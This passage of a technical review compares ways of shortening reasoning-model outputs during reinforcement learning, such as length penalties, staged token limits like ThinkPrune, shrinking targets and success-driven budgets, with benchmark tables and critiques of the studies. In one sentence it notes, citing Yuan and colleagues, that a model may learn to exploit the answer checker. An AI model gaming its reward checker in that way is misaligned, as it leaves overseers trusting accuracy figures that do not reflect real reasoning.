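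GRPO-λ raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from the original model's 81.9% to 83.4% and cut average response length by 47.3%. The general penalty did almost as well before accuracy collapsed, with 81.9% accuracy and responses 44.7% shorter. After as many training steps as GRPO-λ, its accuracy was 68.5% and its responses were 90% shorter. The main benefit of the selective penalty was thus that developers did not have to stop training at the right moment to avoid a collapse.

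Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, saw a similar pattern with a penalty that adapts during training. At first it shortened responses about as fast as a fixed penalty, with similar accuracy. Further training with the fixed penalty led to collapse, while under the adaptive penalty responses levelled off at less than half their original length, with an accuracy loss of under 4 points. For models that can already reason, easing the penalty at the right time seems to matter more than starting it late.

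### A penalty that grows with the solve rate

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and calls to software functions. Their length penalty, like DAPO's, applies only to responses close to the token limit. It starts at 14,000 tokens and rises to a full point at 16,000. For correct answers, they multiply the penalty by the solve rate (the share of the eight responses to the problem that are correct) instead of setting an accuracy threshold.

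A right answer of 15,000 tokens therefore loses 0.125 points if two of the eight responses are right and 0.5 points if all eight are, so the penalty grows automatically as the model gets better at a problem. Wrong answers always receive the full penalty. This resembles the designs that Lee and colleagues found prone to collapse, but shortening a wrong answer of 13,000 tokens does not raise its reward here, which may be why the model trained for hundreds of steps without collapsing.

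The team compared this with applying the same penalty at full strength to every answer. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens. The tests had a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed penalty | Penalty scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% / 16,600 | 71.7% / 11,100 | 78.3% / 11,300 |
| GPQA | 68.8% / 10,500 | 68.9% / 4,500 | 69.8% / 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4% / 3,500 | 75.6% / 1,500 | 77.3% / 1,900 |
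| LiveCodeBench | 61.4% / 14,900 | 67.7% / 7,000 | 70.8% / 7,400 |

The model trained with the scaled penalty was more accurate than the fixed-penalty model on all four benchmarks and used 2% to 28% more tokens. On the six AIME problems that were hardest for the fixed-penalty model, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and responses became longer. But about 5.4 points of the overall 6.6-point gain on AIME came from five problems of medium difficulty. The team also ranked the problems by the fixed-penalty model's own scores, so some of the gain on the hardest six may reflect that model's bad luck on them.

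It is harder to tell how much of the shortening the penalty caused, because there was no run without a length penalty for comparison, and the model might have become more concise anyway. Responses on MMLU-Pro were far below 14,000 tokens even before training, yet their average length fell by almost half, so the model evidently learned a more concise style that carried over to shorter tasks. On AIME, it used about as many reasoning steps as before but roughly 35% fewer tokens per step in correct answers.

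### When measured accuracy misleads

A batch can score well by luck. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, a batch of 64 independent responses will typically score about 5 points above or below that, which is as large as the lazy penalty's tolerance. Responses to the same puzzle also tend to succeed or fail together, so scores vary even more. Because the rule compares each batch with the best so far, one lucky batch raises the standard for all later ones. If the model's accuracy stayed at 80% for 100 batches, the best would probably score about 92%, and the penalty would then apply to only about one batch in ten, which would tend to be those with easier puzzles.

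This error is fairly safe because it leaves the penalty off too often. It matters less while accuracy is still rising or when batches are large, as in DeepScaleR, which had 1,024 responses per batch. But a developer who switched to harder problems mid-training would need to reset the best score, or the penalty might never turn on again.

A more dangerous error is to miss a loss on hard problems because most of the batch is easy. The collapsed model in Dai and colleagues' experiment still scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, compared with 95.4% before training. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 74.1% to 32.1%. If 90% of a batch were like GSM8K and 10% like AIME, average accuracy would fall by only 4.9 points, just within a 5-point tolerance. The penalty would therefore stay on while the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard problems.

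Checking each problem separately avoids this, but a small group gives a noisy estimate. A model that solves a problem half the time will get at least six of eight responses right in about 14% of groups. With a fixed threshold, a lucky group like this can switch the penalty on, whereas with Apriel-Reasoner's scaling it only makes the penalty somewhat stronger. Because there is always a top 20%, GRPO-λ keeps applying the penalty even if accuracy is falling on every problem.

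All these rules also depend on the program that checks the answers. Yuan and colleagues warn that if the checker accepts wrong answers, or the model learns to exploit it, the length penalty will apply to reasoning that does not work. The penalty would stay on because measured accuracy would still be high.

Averaging accuracy over more steps reduces noise but delays the controller's response. Lee and colleagues' controller, ACOER, smooths accuracy over 100 steps before adjusting the penalty. In Dai and colleagues' run with a general penalty, accuracy started to fall after only 40 steps, so such a slow controller needs to start with a weak penalty, as ACOER does.

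## ThinkPrune: lowering a hard token limit in stages

Developers can also use measured accuracy to decide how far to tighten a hard token limit. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model under one limit, test the checkpoints saved during training, and train one of them further under a tighter limit. They use the simplest kind of token limit, with a reward of 1 if the answer checker finds a correct answer before the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The training prompt states the limit, so the model does not have to learn it from failed attempts.

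A limit far below the model's usual length would leave many groups without any reward. Hou and colleagues therefore lower it from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then to 2,000. They borrowed the idea from neural network pruning, where researchers remove some connections, retrain the network to recover its accuracy, and then remove more. One of their models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averages 10,030 tokens before this training on problems from AMC 2023, an American competition easier than AIME. A 2,000-token limit is 20% of that average, but 58% of the 3,422 tokens the model averages after the first two stages.

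### Choosing which version to keep

Between stages, the team tests the saved checkpoints on AIME 2022 and 2023. It keeps the one with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy is at most 10% below the original model's in relative terms. Every stage uses the original model as the baseline, so the permitted losses do not add up. The team uses the same rule to pick the final checkpoint from a one-shot run, which applies a single limit throughout.

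A relative tolerance lets more accurate models lose more percentage points. A model that scores 30% may fall to 27%, while one that scores 80% may fall to 72%. Because the team chooses the shortest version within the tolerance, the chosen model will usually lose some accuracy.

The two competitions have only 60 problems in total, so a version can qualify by luck. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further training with reinforcement learning. It lost 17% of its AIME 2024 score after one-shot training with a 2,000-token limit, well over the tolerance, and 9% after staged training.

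### One-shot and staged limits

Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 past AIME and AMC problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They then tested the models with up to 32,768 tokens per response. Each cell below gives average accuracy and average tokens on MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Limit in training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
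| Original model | 56.8% / 10,355 | 65.7% / 5,914 | 85.6% / 8,763 |
| 4,000 | 58.2% / 5,232 | 64.0% / 4,037 | 83.5% / 5,300 |
| 3,000 | 57.1% / 4,940 | 62.6% / 3,626 | 83.3% / 5,001 |
| 2,000 | 56.9% / 4,650 | 61.7% / 3,429 | 82.7% / 4,824 |
| 4,000 → 3,000 | 57.1% / 4,062 | 64.2% / 3,741 | 82.9% / 4,936 |
| 4,000 → 3,000 → 2,000 | 57.4% / 3,574 | 63.2% / 3,370 | 82.4% / 4,494 |

Lowering the limit in stages made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses 23% shorter than training with a 2,000-token limit from the start, with slightly higher accuracy. For DeepScaleR, the staged model was 1.5 points more accurate than the one trained without stages, and its responses were almost the same length.

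Staging did not improve the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba. The staged version used 7% fewer tokens than the one-shot version and scored 0.3 points lower. During training, the model's average response on AIME could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with accuracy close to the original, but below a certain length accuracy dropped sharply. The staged version ended at 7,631 tokens. Hou and colleagues think the budget was too tight for this model, but they did not tune it further because of the computation required. Stopping at the 4,000-token limit looks like the better choice. It reduced token use by 40% and accuracy by 2.1 points, while the next two stages shortened responses by a further 15% and lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points.

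Staged models also train for longer than one-shot models, which could explain part of the difference between them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, trained DeepScaleR for 500 steps with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens and a reward for correctness alone, which is very close to one-shot ThinkPrune. Responses kept getting shorter throughout the run, so longer training could account for some of the 23% saving on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. But accuracy in that run became erratic and slowly declined, so extra training is a weaker explanation for the result on DeepScaleR, where staging preserved accuracy. A better test would train the one-shot model for as many steps as the three stages combined. It would also repeat both runs, because about half of staging's advantage on DeepScaleR comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

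Hou and colleagues also compared the staged limit with Kimi k1.5's length reward. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Kimi's reward gave 56.7% accuracy with 4,150 tokens, so the staged limit was slightly more accurate and used slightly fewer tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter version, both methods reached 75.1%, but the staged limit used 14% fewer tokens. EfficientReason, a third method, which penalizes length relative to the group, performed about the same on the larger model as one-shot ThinkPrune with a 4,000-token limit. Both reached 75.8% accuracy with about 5,900 tokens. The paper's comparison with EfficientReason on the smaller model is unreliable because it appears to mix scores from two answer checkers.

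### Models with and without earlier reinforcement learning

Hou and colleagues call R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B unsaturated because it learned to reason only by imitating R1's responses. They call DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B saturated because both had already been through reinforcement learning. The idea is that an unsaturated model can still gain accuracy from any kind of reinforcement learning, which can offset the accuracy it loses by writing less.

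The 7-billion-parameter model, which also had no earlier reinforcement learning, is a further test. The table shows how each model changed after all three stages, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model | Earlier reinforcement learning | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | +0.3 | −2.3 | +2.9 | +1.5 | −65% |
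| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | −0.3 | −3.2 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −41% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Yes | −1.6 | −3.8 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −43% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | −1.3 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −49% |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on every benchmark, so pruning can reduce accuracy even in a model that has had no earlier reinforcement learning. It lost less on average than the two saturated models, which suggests that the two kinds of model differ in degree.

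QwQ-32B's large point loss on AIME is partly due to the selection rule, which allows a model to lose up to 10% of its score. The four models lost 8%, 6%, 9% and 8% of their AIME scores, but QwQ-32B started with a higher score, so a similar percentage loss meant more points.

Response length before training may matter too. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote the longest responses of the four models, and some may have reached the test limit without giving an answer. Shortening would help any model finish such responses. DeepScaleR had less to gain from this because its responses were already 43% shorter.

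### Why responses still exceed the limit

After training with a final limit of 2,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 5,631 tokens per response on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B averaged 7,631. The tests did not enforce this limit, and the models had learned to write more concisely, not to count tokens reliably.

Training also does little to directly shorten responses to the hardest problems, because a group of rollouts contributes nothing if none of them reaches an answer within the token limit. Responses to these problems get shorter mainly because what the model learns on easier ones carries over.

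On average, pruning shortened responses by similar proportions on easier and harder problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses shrank by 65% on MATH500 and 64% on the much harder AIME. The reductions were 39% and 44% for DeepScaleR, and 50% and 45% for QwQ-32B. Responses to hard problems stayed long because they were long before pruning. Hou and colleagues take these long responses as a sign that the model can still reason deeply, and they argue that pruning adapts to difficulty, but the average lengths do not show much adaptation.

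The models lost accuracy on AIME even with a test limit of 32,768 tokens, which also suggests that they sometimes stop too early. This resembles the length-overfitting that Kimi K2.5's developers saw in models trained under rigid budgets.

Whether pruning is worth this loss depends on how many tokens the user allows. Hou and colleagues measured 40.3% accuracy on AIME 2024 for the original DeepScaleR and 37.2% for the version pruned at 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues tested with a maximum of 8,000 tokens and found 33.8% for the original and 36.0% for ThinkPrune. The tighter test limit lowered the original model's score by 6.5 points and the pruned model's by only 1.2, which put the pruned model ahead.

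### What the models stopped writing

Most of the removed text seems to be repeated checking. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solves the equation $x = \sqrt{11 - 2x} + 4$. The original model used 455 tokens to solve it and 1,216 more on four rounds of checking. After pruning, the model used 418 tokens for the solution and 132 for a single check. Some checking is necessary because squaring both sides produces a false solution, $x = 1$, and the pruned model still correctly gave 5 as the only answer.

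Pruning can also leave room for a second attempt when thinking is limited. A developer can limit any model's thinking by interrupting it at a set number of tokens and making the model answer, a technique called budget forcing. In one example, the models had 2,000 tokens to find the fewest miles a person could walk in February by walking four miles every third day. The original model used 453 tokens to understand the problem and 991 to check its first answer. It ran out of tokens during its second attempt and gave the wrong answer, 40. The pruned model used 166 tokens to understand the problem and completed a second attempt, which produced the right answer, 36. Across MATH500, the pruned model matched the original's accuracy under budget forcing with about half the thinking tokens.

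Hou and colleagues looked for the same pattern across MATH500 by counting certain phrases per 1,000 tokens. Signs of hesitation such as "wait" became much rarer, phrases that introduce a check became slightly rarer, and words such as "therefore" became slightly more common. Because the responses were also 65% shorter, a typical response contained only about a third as many checks as before.

The team also had GPT-4o label the steps in each response. Computation and the use of known theorems made up a larger share after pruning, while rechecking, exploring other approaches and presenting the answer made up a smaller one. The labels don't show whether the removed text was needed. The model may have needed some of the discarded checks and alternative approaches for the AIME problems it no longer solved.

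Responses also became shorter outside mathematics. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses became 54% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 34.2%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they became 56% shorter, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 48.3%. Another language model could predict the text about as well as before, a rough sign that it remained readable.

### DeepScaleR's rising limit

Luo, Tan and colleagues raised the token limit twice when training DeepScaleR, released in 2025, whereas ThinkPrune lowers it. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

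| Token limit | Training steps | AIME 2024 accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 to 1,040 | 33% |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 38% |
| 24,000 | From 1,520 | 43% |

Agentica's model card for *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* lists 43% at the end of the second stage but 38% at the start of the third. The table uses the figures from Agentica's later card for a programming model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*.

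The main aim was to save computing time. Luo and colleagues used 3,800 GPU hours, compared with the 70,000 or more they estimated for reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of this size. Some of the saving came from fewer training steps rather than the limit, since DeepScaleR took about 1,750 steps and the estimate assumed about 8,000.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *FASTCURL* that the developers began with a limit of 8,000 tokens because the model's long responses often contained useless repetition. They raised it to 16,000 when responses began to lengthen again after about 1,000 steps, and to 24,000 when the gains in accuracy levelled off.

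The rising schedule therefore began with a sharp cut. Over 40% of rollouts hit the limit at the start. *SIRI* (2025) notes that accuracy rose during the first stage while response length fell sharply. This stage worked much like a loose version of ThinkPrune. The later stages allowed longer reasoning after the model had become less repetitive.

Some of the reported gains may come from the limits themselves. Agentica reports that the model's AIME accuracy was 22.9% at the start of the first stage, although the same model scores 28.8% when it can write at length. Agentica probably measured the lower figure under the 8,000-token limit. If it measured the other stages the same way, raising the limit would have increased the score immediately by cutting off fewer answers.

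ThinkPrune can be applied after DeepScaleR's training. Hou and colleagues got 57.4% accuracy with 3,574 tokens when they pruned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B directly, and 63.2% with 3,370 tokens when they pruned DeepScaleR, which is the same model after training with the rising limit. The extra training and the larger set of problems must explain part of the gain in accuracy, but the result supports training for accuracy first and brevity later, as Kimi k1.5's developers did.

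Later developers disagree about whether to start with a low limit. Song and colleagues used four stages, sorted the problems by prompt length, and matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% on AIME with about half the training steps. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) abandons the rising limit that worked for the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model. The team found that raising the limit later could not fully repair the damage from a low initial limit, so it trained with a single limit of 64,000 tokens. It then shortened the responses in a separate phase that moved reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones. A low initial limit probably helps when most of the excess length is repetition and does harm when the model already uses its long responses well.

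### Evidence from 2026

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B all date from early 2025, and newer models have far surpassed them. No direct comparison of one-shot and staged limits seems to exist for a stronger model from 2026. The later evidence is mainly about fixed limits.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on DeepScaleR helps explain why a token limit can damage a model. They took correct responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the original model and cut them at 4,000. About 29% then failed the answer check, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the closing steps. GRPO would discourage every token in such a response, including the sound reasoning. Entropy also fell rapidly in their run with a fixed limit. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters in ThinkPrune, since the last checkpoint may be considerably worse than an earlier one.

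DeepCoder and DAPO both handle this problem by leaving cut-off responses out of the update. That suits a model meant to reason at length, but it would remove most of ThinkPrune's pressure to keep responses short. Wang and colleagues keep the limit, but divide each response into steps and measure the model's confidence in each step by the probability it assigned to the words. In failed responses, they set the advantage of the most confident 30% of steps to zero, so that training does not discourage them. In correct responses, they do the same to the least confident 30%, so that training does not reinforce them. This raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 54.5% and cut response length from 3,775 tokens to 3,407, though each training step took 17% longer. ThinkPrune reached 53.4% with 4,004 tokens in the same tests.

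A larger model can also shorten its responses without any tightening of the limit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained under a fixed limit, with a token budget shared between problems. Its average output fell from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens, while its accuracy reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51. Sharing the budget encourages brevity even before the model reaches the limit, because tokens used on one problem are unavailable for the next.

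## Train Long, Think Short: a target length that shrinks during training

Where ThinkPrune lowers a hard limit, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, lower a target length. A response that misses the target loses some or all of a separate reward for length, but nothing else. At training step $t$, the target is

$$B(t) = \max\left(1,\; B_0 \cdot \gamma^{\lfloor t/T \rfloor}\right)$$

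where $B_0$ is the starting target, $\gamma$ is the factor applied at each cut and $T$ is the number of steps between cuts. The half-brackets round down, so the target stays level for $T$ steps and then drops. The default run starts at 256 tokens, with $\gamma = 0.7$ and $T = 150$, and lasts 600 steps. The model therefore trains for 150 steps each at 256, 179, 125 and 88 tokens, though the team gives the last figure as 87. The prompt tells the model to use exactly the current number of tokens.

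### A reward that peaks at the target

With a maximum of 1 and a current target of $L$ tokens, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}}(\ell) = \begin{cases} \ell / L & \text{if } \ell \le L \\ 2 - \ell / L & \text{if } L < \ell \le 2L \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > 2L \end{cases}$$

The reward rises with length up to the target, so the model has an incentive to pad a finished answer that is below the target rather than to answer in as few tokens as possible.

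Wrong answers earn the length reward too. The total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for correctness, length and use of the required tags. Hammoud and colleagues tried weights of 0.3 for correctness and 0.6 for length, and also the reverse. The table shows the totals at a target of 87 tokens, leaving out the tag reward and assuming that the correctness and length rewards each have a maximum of 1.

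| Response | Correctness 0.3, length 0.6 | Correctness 0.6, length 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 87 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right, 130 tokens | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, 87 tokens | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, 20 tokens | 0.14 | 0.07 |

With the heavier weight on length, a wrong answer at the target length gets twice the reward of a right answer more than double that length. If a group had two of each, GRPO would give the right answers an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, the reverse of what correctness alone would give. A right answer must be between 44 and 130 tokens long to get a higher reward than a wrong answer at the target length. With the heavier weight on correctness, a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

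The length-heavy run still reached 85.37% on GSM8K, with 92.3 tokens per response. This is not very surprising, because correct answers still earn 0.3 more reward than wrong ones of similar length, and most elementary word problems fit into 87 tokens. The length-heavy weighting is riskier on problems that need 200 tokens. The correctness-heavy run reached 87.34% with 93.5 tokens, and it was also one or two points better on two related benchmarks. On these figures, the heavier weight on correctness is better, since it adds about two points of accuracy for about one more token per response, although Hammoud and colleagues describe the weights as a way to trade accuracy for brevity. They do not state the weights for their main comparison.

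### Shrinking and fixed targets compared

For that comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with the shrinking target and with a fixed target of 87 tokens. They trained one pair of models on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and another pair on MATH500. SVAMP also contains elementary word problems, and GSM+ contains GSM8K problems altered to mislead.

| Training problems | Test problems | Fixed target | Shrinking target |
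|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.71% | 86.20% |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 77.67% | 85.00% |
| GSM8K | GSM+ | 62.75% | 67.58% |
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 38.80% | 43.40% |

On GSM8K, the two models' outputs were almost the same length, 87.0 tokens with the fixed target and 88.8 with the shrinking one. The original model used 258.4 tokens and scored 83.55%. Compared with that score, training at 87 tokens from the start lowered accuracy slightly, while shrinking the target gradually raised it somewhat.

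The last row, MATH500, is weaker evidence than the others. The benchmark has only 500 problems, and the team describes no split between training and testing, so both models were apparently tested on problems they had trained on. The gain of 4.6 points amounts to 23 problems, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. The gains on GSM8K and SVAMP are each more than two standard errors. But these standard errors only account for chance in which problems are in the test. The team reports a single score for each setting, with no spread across repeated training runs.

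The response lengths on MATH500 suggest one reason why gradual cuts might help. The model with the fixed target averaged 179.3 tokens, and the one with the shrinking target averaged 137.1. Under the fixed target, the length reward is zero beyond 174 tokens, twice the target, so shortening a response from 250 tokens to 180 doesn't increase it. After a 30% cut in the target, a response that exactly matched the old target still earns 57% of the length reward, and shortening it toward the new target earns more.

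Hammoud and colleagues state that the trained model stays within about 5% of its target on average. That is true on GSM8K and SVAMP, but the same model averages 110 tokens on GSM+, and the model trained on MATH500 exceeds its target by more than half.

### The size and number of the cuts

Train Long, Think Short also varied how the target fell from 256 to 87 tokens, and replaced the triangular length reward with a flat band, which gives the full reward to any response up to the target. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count. The scores for three exponential cuts match those of the GSM8K-trained model above, so MATH500 is probably a fair test here.

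| Schedule | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM+ | MATH500 | College Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, at step 300 | 86.8% / 178 | 88.0% / 167 | 67.5% / 204 | 9.8% / 336 | 10.1% / 357 | 52.4% / 248 |
| Three exponential cuts | 86.2% / 89 | 85.0% / 90 | 67.6% / 110 | 37.4% / 201 | 13.4% / 187 | 57.9% / 135 |
| Seven exponential cuts | 84.7% / 103 | 84.3% / 96 | 66.6% / 124 | 38.4% / 132 | 15.3% / 119 | 57.9% / 115 |
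| Three equal cuts | 86.3% / 107 | 87.3% / 97 | 66.4% / 143 | 42.8% / 198 | 17.2% / 154 | 60.0% / 140 |
| Three exponential cuts, flat band | 84.6% / 70 | 82.0% / 61 | 64.6% / 98 | 30.8% / 112 | 13.1% / 132 | 55.0% / 94 |

Hammoud and colleagues call the single cut a slow decay and conclude that tightening late harms hard problems. But this model spent 300 steps at 87 tokens, twice as long as the model with three cuts, and still averaged 178 tokens on GSM8K. The cut was late, but it was also very large. It left a 256-token response at almost three times the target, well into the region where the length reward is flat. The fixed-target run started with the same gap and closed it on GSM8K, so the gap cannot be the whole explanation. But that run had twice as many steps at 87 tokens, and the untrained model may have produced more short responses for GRPO to reinforce.

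Unfinished answers or missing answer tags are more likely causes of the 9.8% score on MATH500 than too little reasoning, because the model wrote its longest responses on the two hardest benchmarks. This one score accounts for nearly all of the gap in average accuracy between the single cut and the three exponential ones.

The equal cuts lower the target through roughly 200 and 143 tokens. They gave the best average, mostly because of MATH500 and College Math. The team attributes this to a gentler, more uniform reduction, but in relative terms the reduction is gentler only at the start. The first equal cut removes 22% of the target and the last removes 39%, while each exponential cut removes 30%. If the result holds up, it favours starting slowly. *ORBIT* (2026) instead makes equal relative cuts, halving a hard limit at each stage so that every cut puts comparable pressure on the responses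 that remain. Under Hammoud and colleagues' triangular length reward, halving the target would leave a response at the old target with no length reward.

With the flat band, responses on GSM8K shrank to 70 tokens even though going below 87 earns no extra reward. This is probably because response lengths vary, so the average has to fall below the target to keep most responses out of the declining region. The extra shortening probably caused some of the lost accuracy. Compared with the flat-band model, the seven-cut model with the triangle wrote only slightly more on MATH500 and slightly less on College Math, but scored 7.6 and 2.2 points higher.

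### Longer reasoning

The runs do not really test whether the model first learns to reason at length and then learns to compress, as the title suggests. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model that already averaged 258 tokens on GSM8K, so the "long" phase held it near its usual length. The team acknowledges that it tested only one model and no target above 256 tokens. A run at 256 tokens throughout would show how much of the accuracy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning before the cuts. A run with the same four targets in another order would show whether the targets have to shrink.

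Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, applied a similar schedule to two 14-billion-parameter models that do reason at length, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-14B. By mid-training they mean a stage between a model's initial training on raw text and its later training on tasks. The model reasons about a passage of mathematical text and predicts the next token, earning a reward for an exact match and the same triangular reward for length. The target is

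$$B_t = \max\left(B_{\min},\; \lfloor 800 \cdot 0.2^{\,t/T} \rfloor\right)$$

where $T$ is now the total number of steps and $B_{\min}$ is 1. The target falls smoothly from 800 tokens to 357 halfway through and 160 at the end.

The trained models averaged 188 and 186 tokens, compared with 1,305 and 1,577 for the originals. Without the token budget, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 40.2% for the R1 model and from 59.1% to 48.7% for the Qwen model. A budget therefore seems to help on this task, where the original models' long deliberation was mostly unproductive. But Tian and colleagues compare a shrinking budget with no budget, not with a fixed one, and their test has only 200 examples. In later training on mathematics problems, the shortened models wrote more again and their accuracy rose, so at least some of the shortening was reversible.

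Allowing more tokens at test time may not undo the effects of training under a short limit. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small reasoning models under fixed token limits and tested them under much higher ones. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, beat the original model on AIME by 34.8 points when both had 4,000 tokens. When both had 64,000, it scored 30.2 points lower than the original and used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with the original's 27,300. In all 18 runs on competition mathematics (three models, two limits each and three random seeds), the trained model did better than the original at the training limit and worse at the higher one. Making the trained model continue with "Wait" did not raise its AIME score.

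The loss depended on the task and on the training problems. With a training limit of 8,000 tokens, the same model scored only 1.0 point below the original on LiveCodeBench when both had 64,000 tokens, and it wrote 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320. Training on GSM8K, whose problems need much less reasoning, raised the AIME score by 11.6 points at 8,000 tokens and lowered it by 6.8 at 64,000. Harder training problems led to a larger gain at 8,000 tokens, 41.3 points, but also a larger loss at 64,000, 22.3 points. Adding DAPO's gradual penalty before the limit made the gain smaller and the loss larger.

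These results came from fixed hard limits, and a shrinking target might not cause the same damage, but they show why comparing models only at the final length is not enough. Hammoud and colleagues' trained model beats the original model on GSM8K even when the original writes three times as much, but longer reasoning can add little on elementary problems.

### Budgets that follow the model's success

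A fixed schedule tightens whether or not the model is ready. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) instead sets a hard limit, or budget, for each problem based on the model's recent results. The system keeps the last 10 or 15 rollouts for a problem and finds the smallest budget, no lower than the final budget, at which at least half of them would have earned a reward.

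Suppose eight of ten rollouts are correct, and those eight are 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 110 and 130 tokens long. The budget is then 80 tokens, because half of the ten rollouts are correct and fit within that length. The budget falls as responses get shorter, and can rise again if the model starts failing. If only three of ten are correct, the threshold drops to 30% and the budget expands to fit all three. When none are correct, the published algorithm sets the budget to its final value, although Tzannetos and colleagues describe leaving it unrestricted.

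"Train Long, Think Short" supports the method with a simplified problem, a path of $H$ left-or-right choices on which only the path that always goes left meets the final budget. A learner that chooses at random needs about $2^H$ attempts to find it. A budget that starts loose and tightens can first reward the half of all paths that begin with a left turn, then the half of those that turn left again, so the learner picks up one choice at a time. The number of attempts then grows with $H^3$. For 20 choices, the paper's formula gives about 12,400 attempts at its 95% setting, compared with about a million for random choice. The guarantee is modest, since a learner that just meets it completes the whole path only about 14% of the time, but by then successes are common enough to learn from.

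The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, with final budgets of 10% to 35% of the original response length. The table gives the share of answers that were both correct and within the final budget, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | SVAMP, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-driven budget for each problem | 74% | 63% | 60% | 53% |
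| One success-driven budget for all problems | 63% | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Preset exponential decay | 55% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Final budget from the start | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft length penalty | 69% | 54% | 50% | 47% |

Starting at the final budget failed completely in three of the four settings because the models almost never earned a reward. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), reward under fixed limits of 128 and 256 tokens also stayed near zero at first, but it began to rise after tens to hundreds of passes through the data. Hammoud and colleagues always gave the reward for a correct answer in their fixed-target runs, which probably explains why their gradual schedule gained only a few points over a fixed target. The soft penalty in the last row avoids the problem in the same way, and it came within 10 points of the success-driven budget in every setting without any schedule.

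Tzannetos and colleagues' budgets were also tight enough to remove the reasoning. On SVAMP, Qwen's responses fell from about 138 tokens to 3, which is little more than the answer. Accuracy was 74%, close to the original model's 77%, but the same model trained without a budget reached 91%. Leaving out the reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 17 points compared with training without a budget.

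Other methods also set budgets problem by problem. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes shifting tokens during training towards problems that the model currently struggles with. *ExpThink* (2026) uses the shortest correct response so far as the target for each problem. In a run of about 55 steps on DeepScaleR's training problems, the average response shrank only from 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the average of those shortest correct responses ended up about 5,400 tokens lower. The model could evidently solve many problems far more briefly than it usually did. But a single lucky guess can set a target too short for the model to meet by reasoning, and the target never rises. Tzannetos and colleagues' rule is safer in this respect because a budget has to fit several recent successes, and old ones drop out of the calculation.

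## A controlled study of collapse under length penalties

The runs that collapsed in earlier sections differed in model, algorithm, training data and reward, so it is hard to tell what caused the collapse. Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs, changing only the reward between runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on about 15,000 mathematics problems with standard GRPO. Every run lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per group and a maximum of 8,192 thinking tokens. They tested the models on MATH500 every 200 steps.

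A run counts as collapsed if its average chain of thought falls below a threshold (500 tokens for MATH500) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

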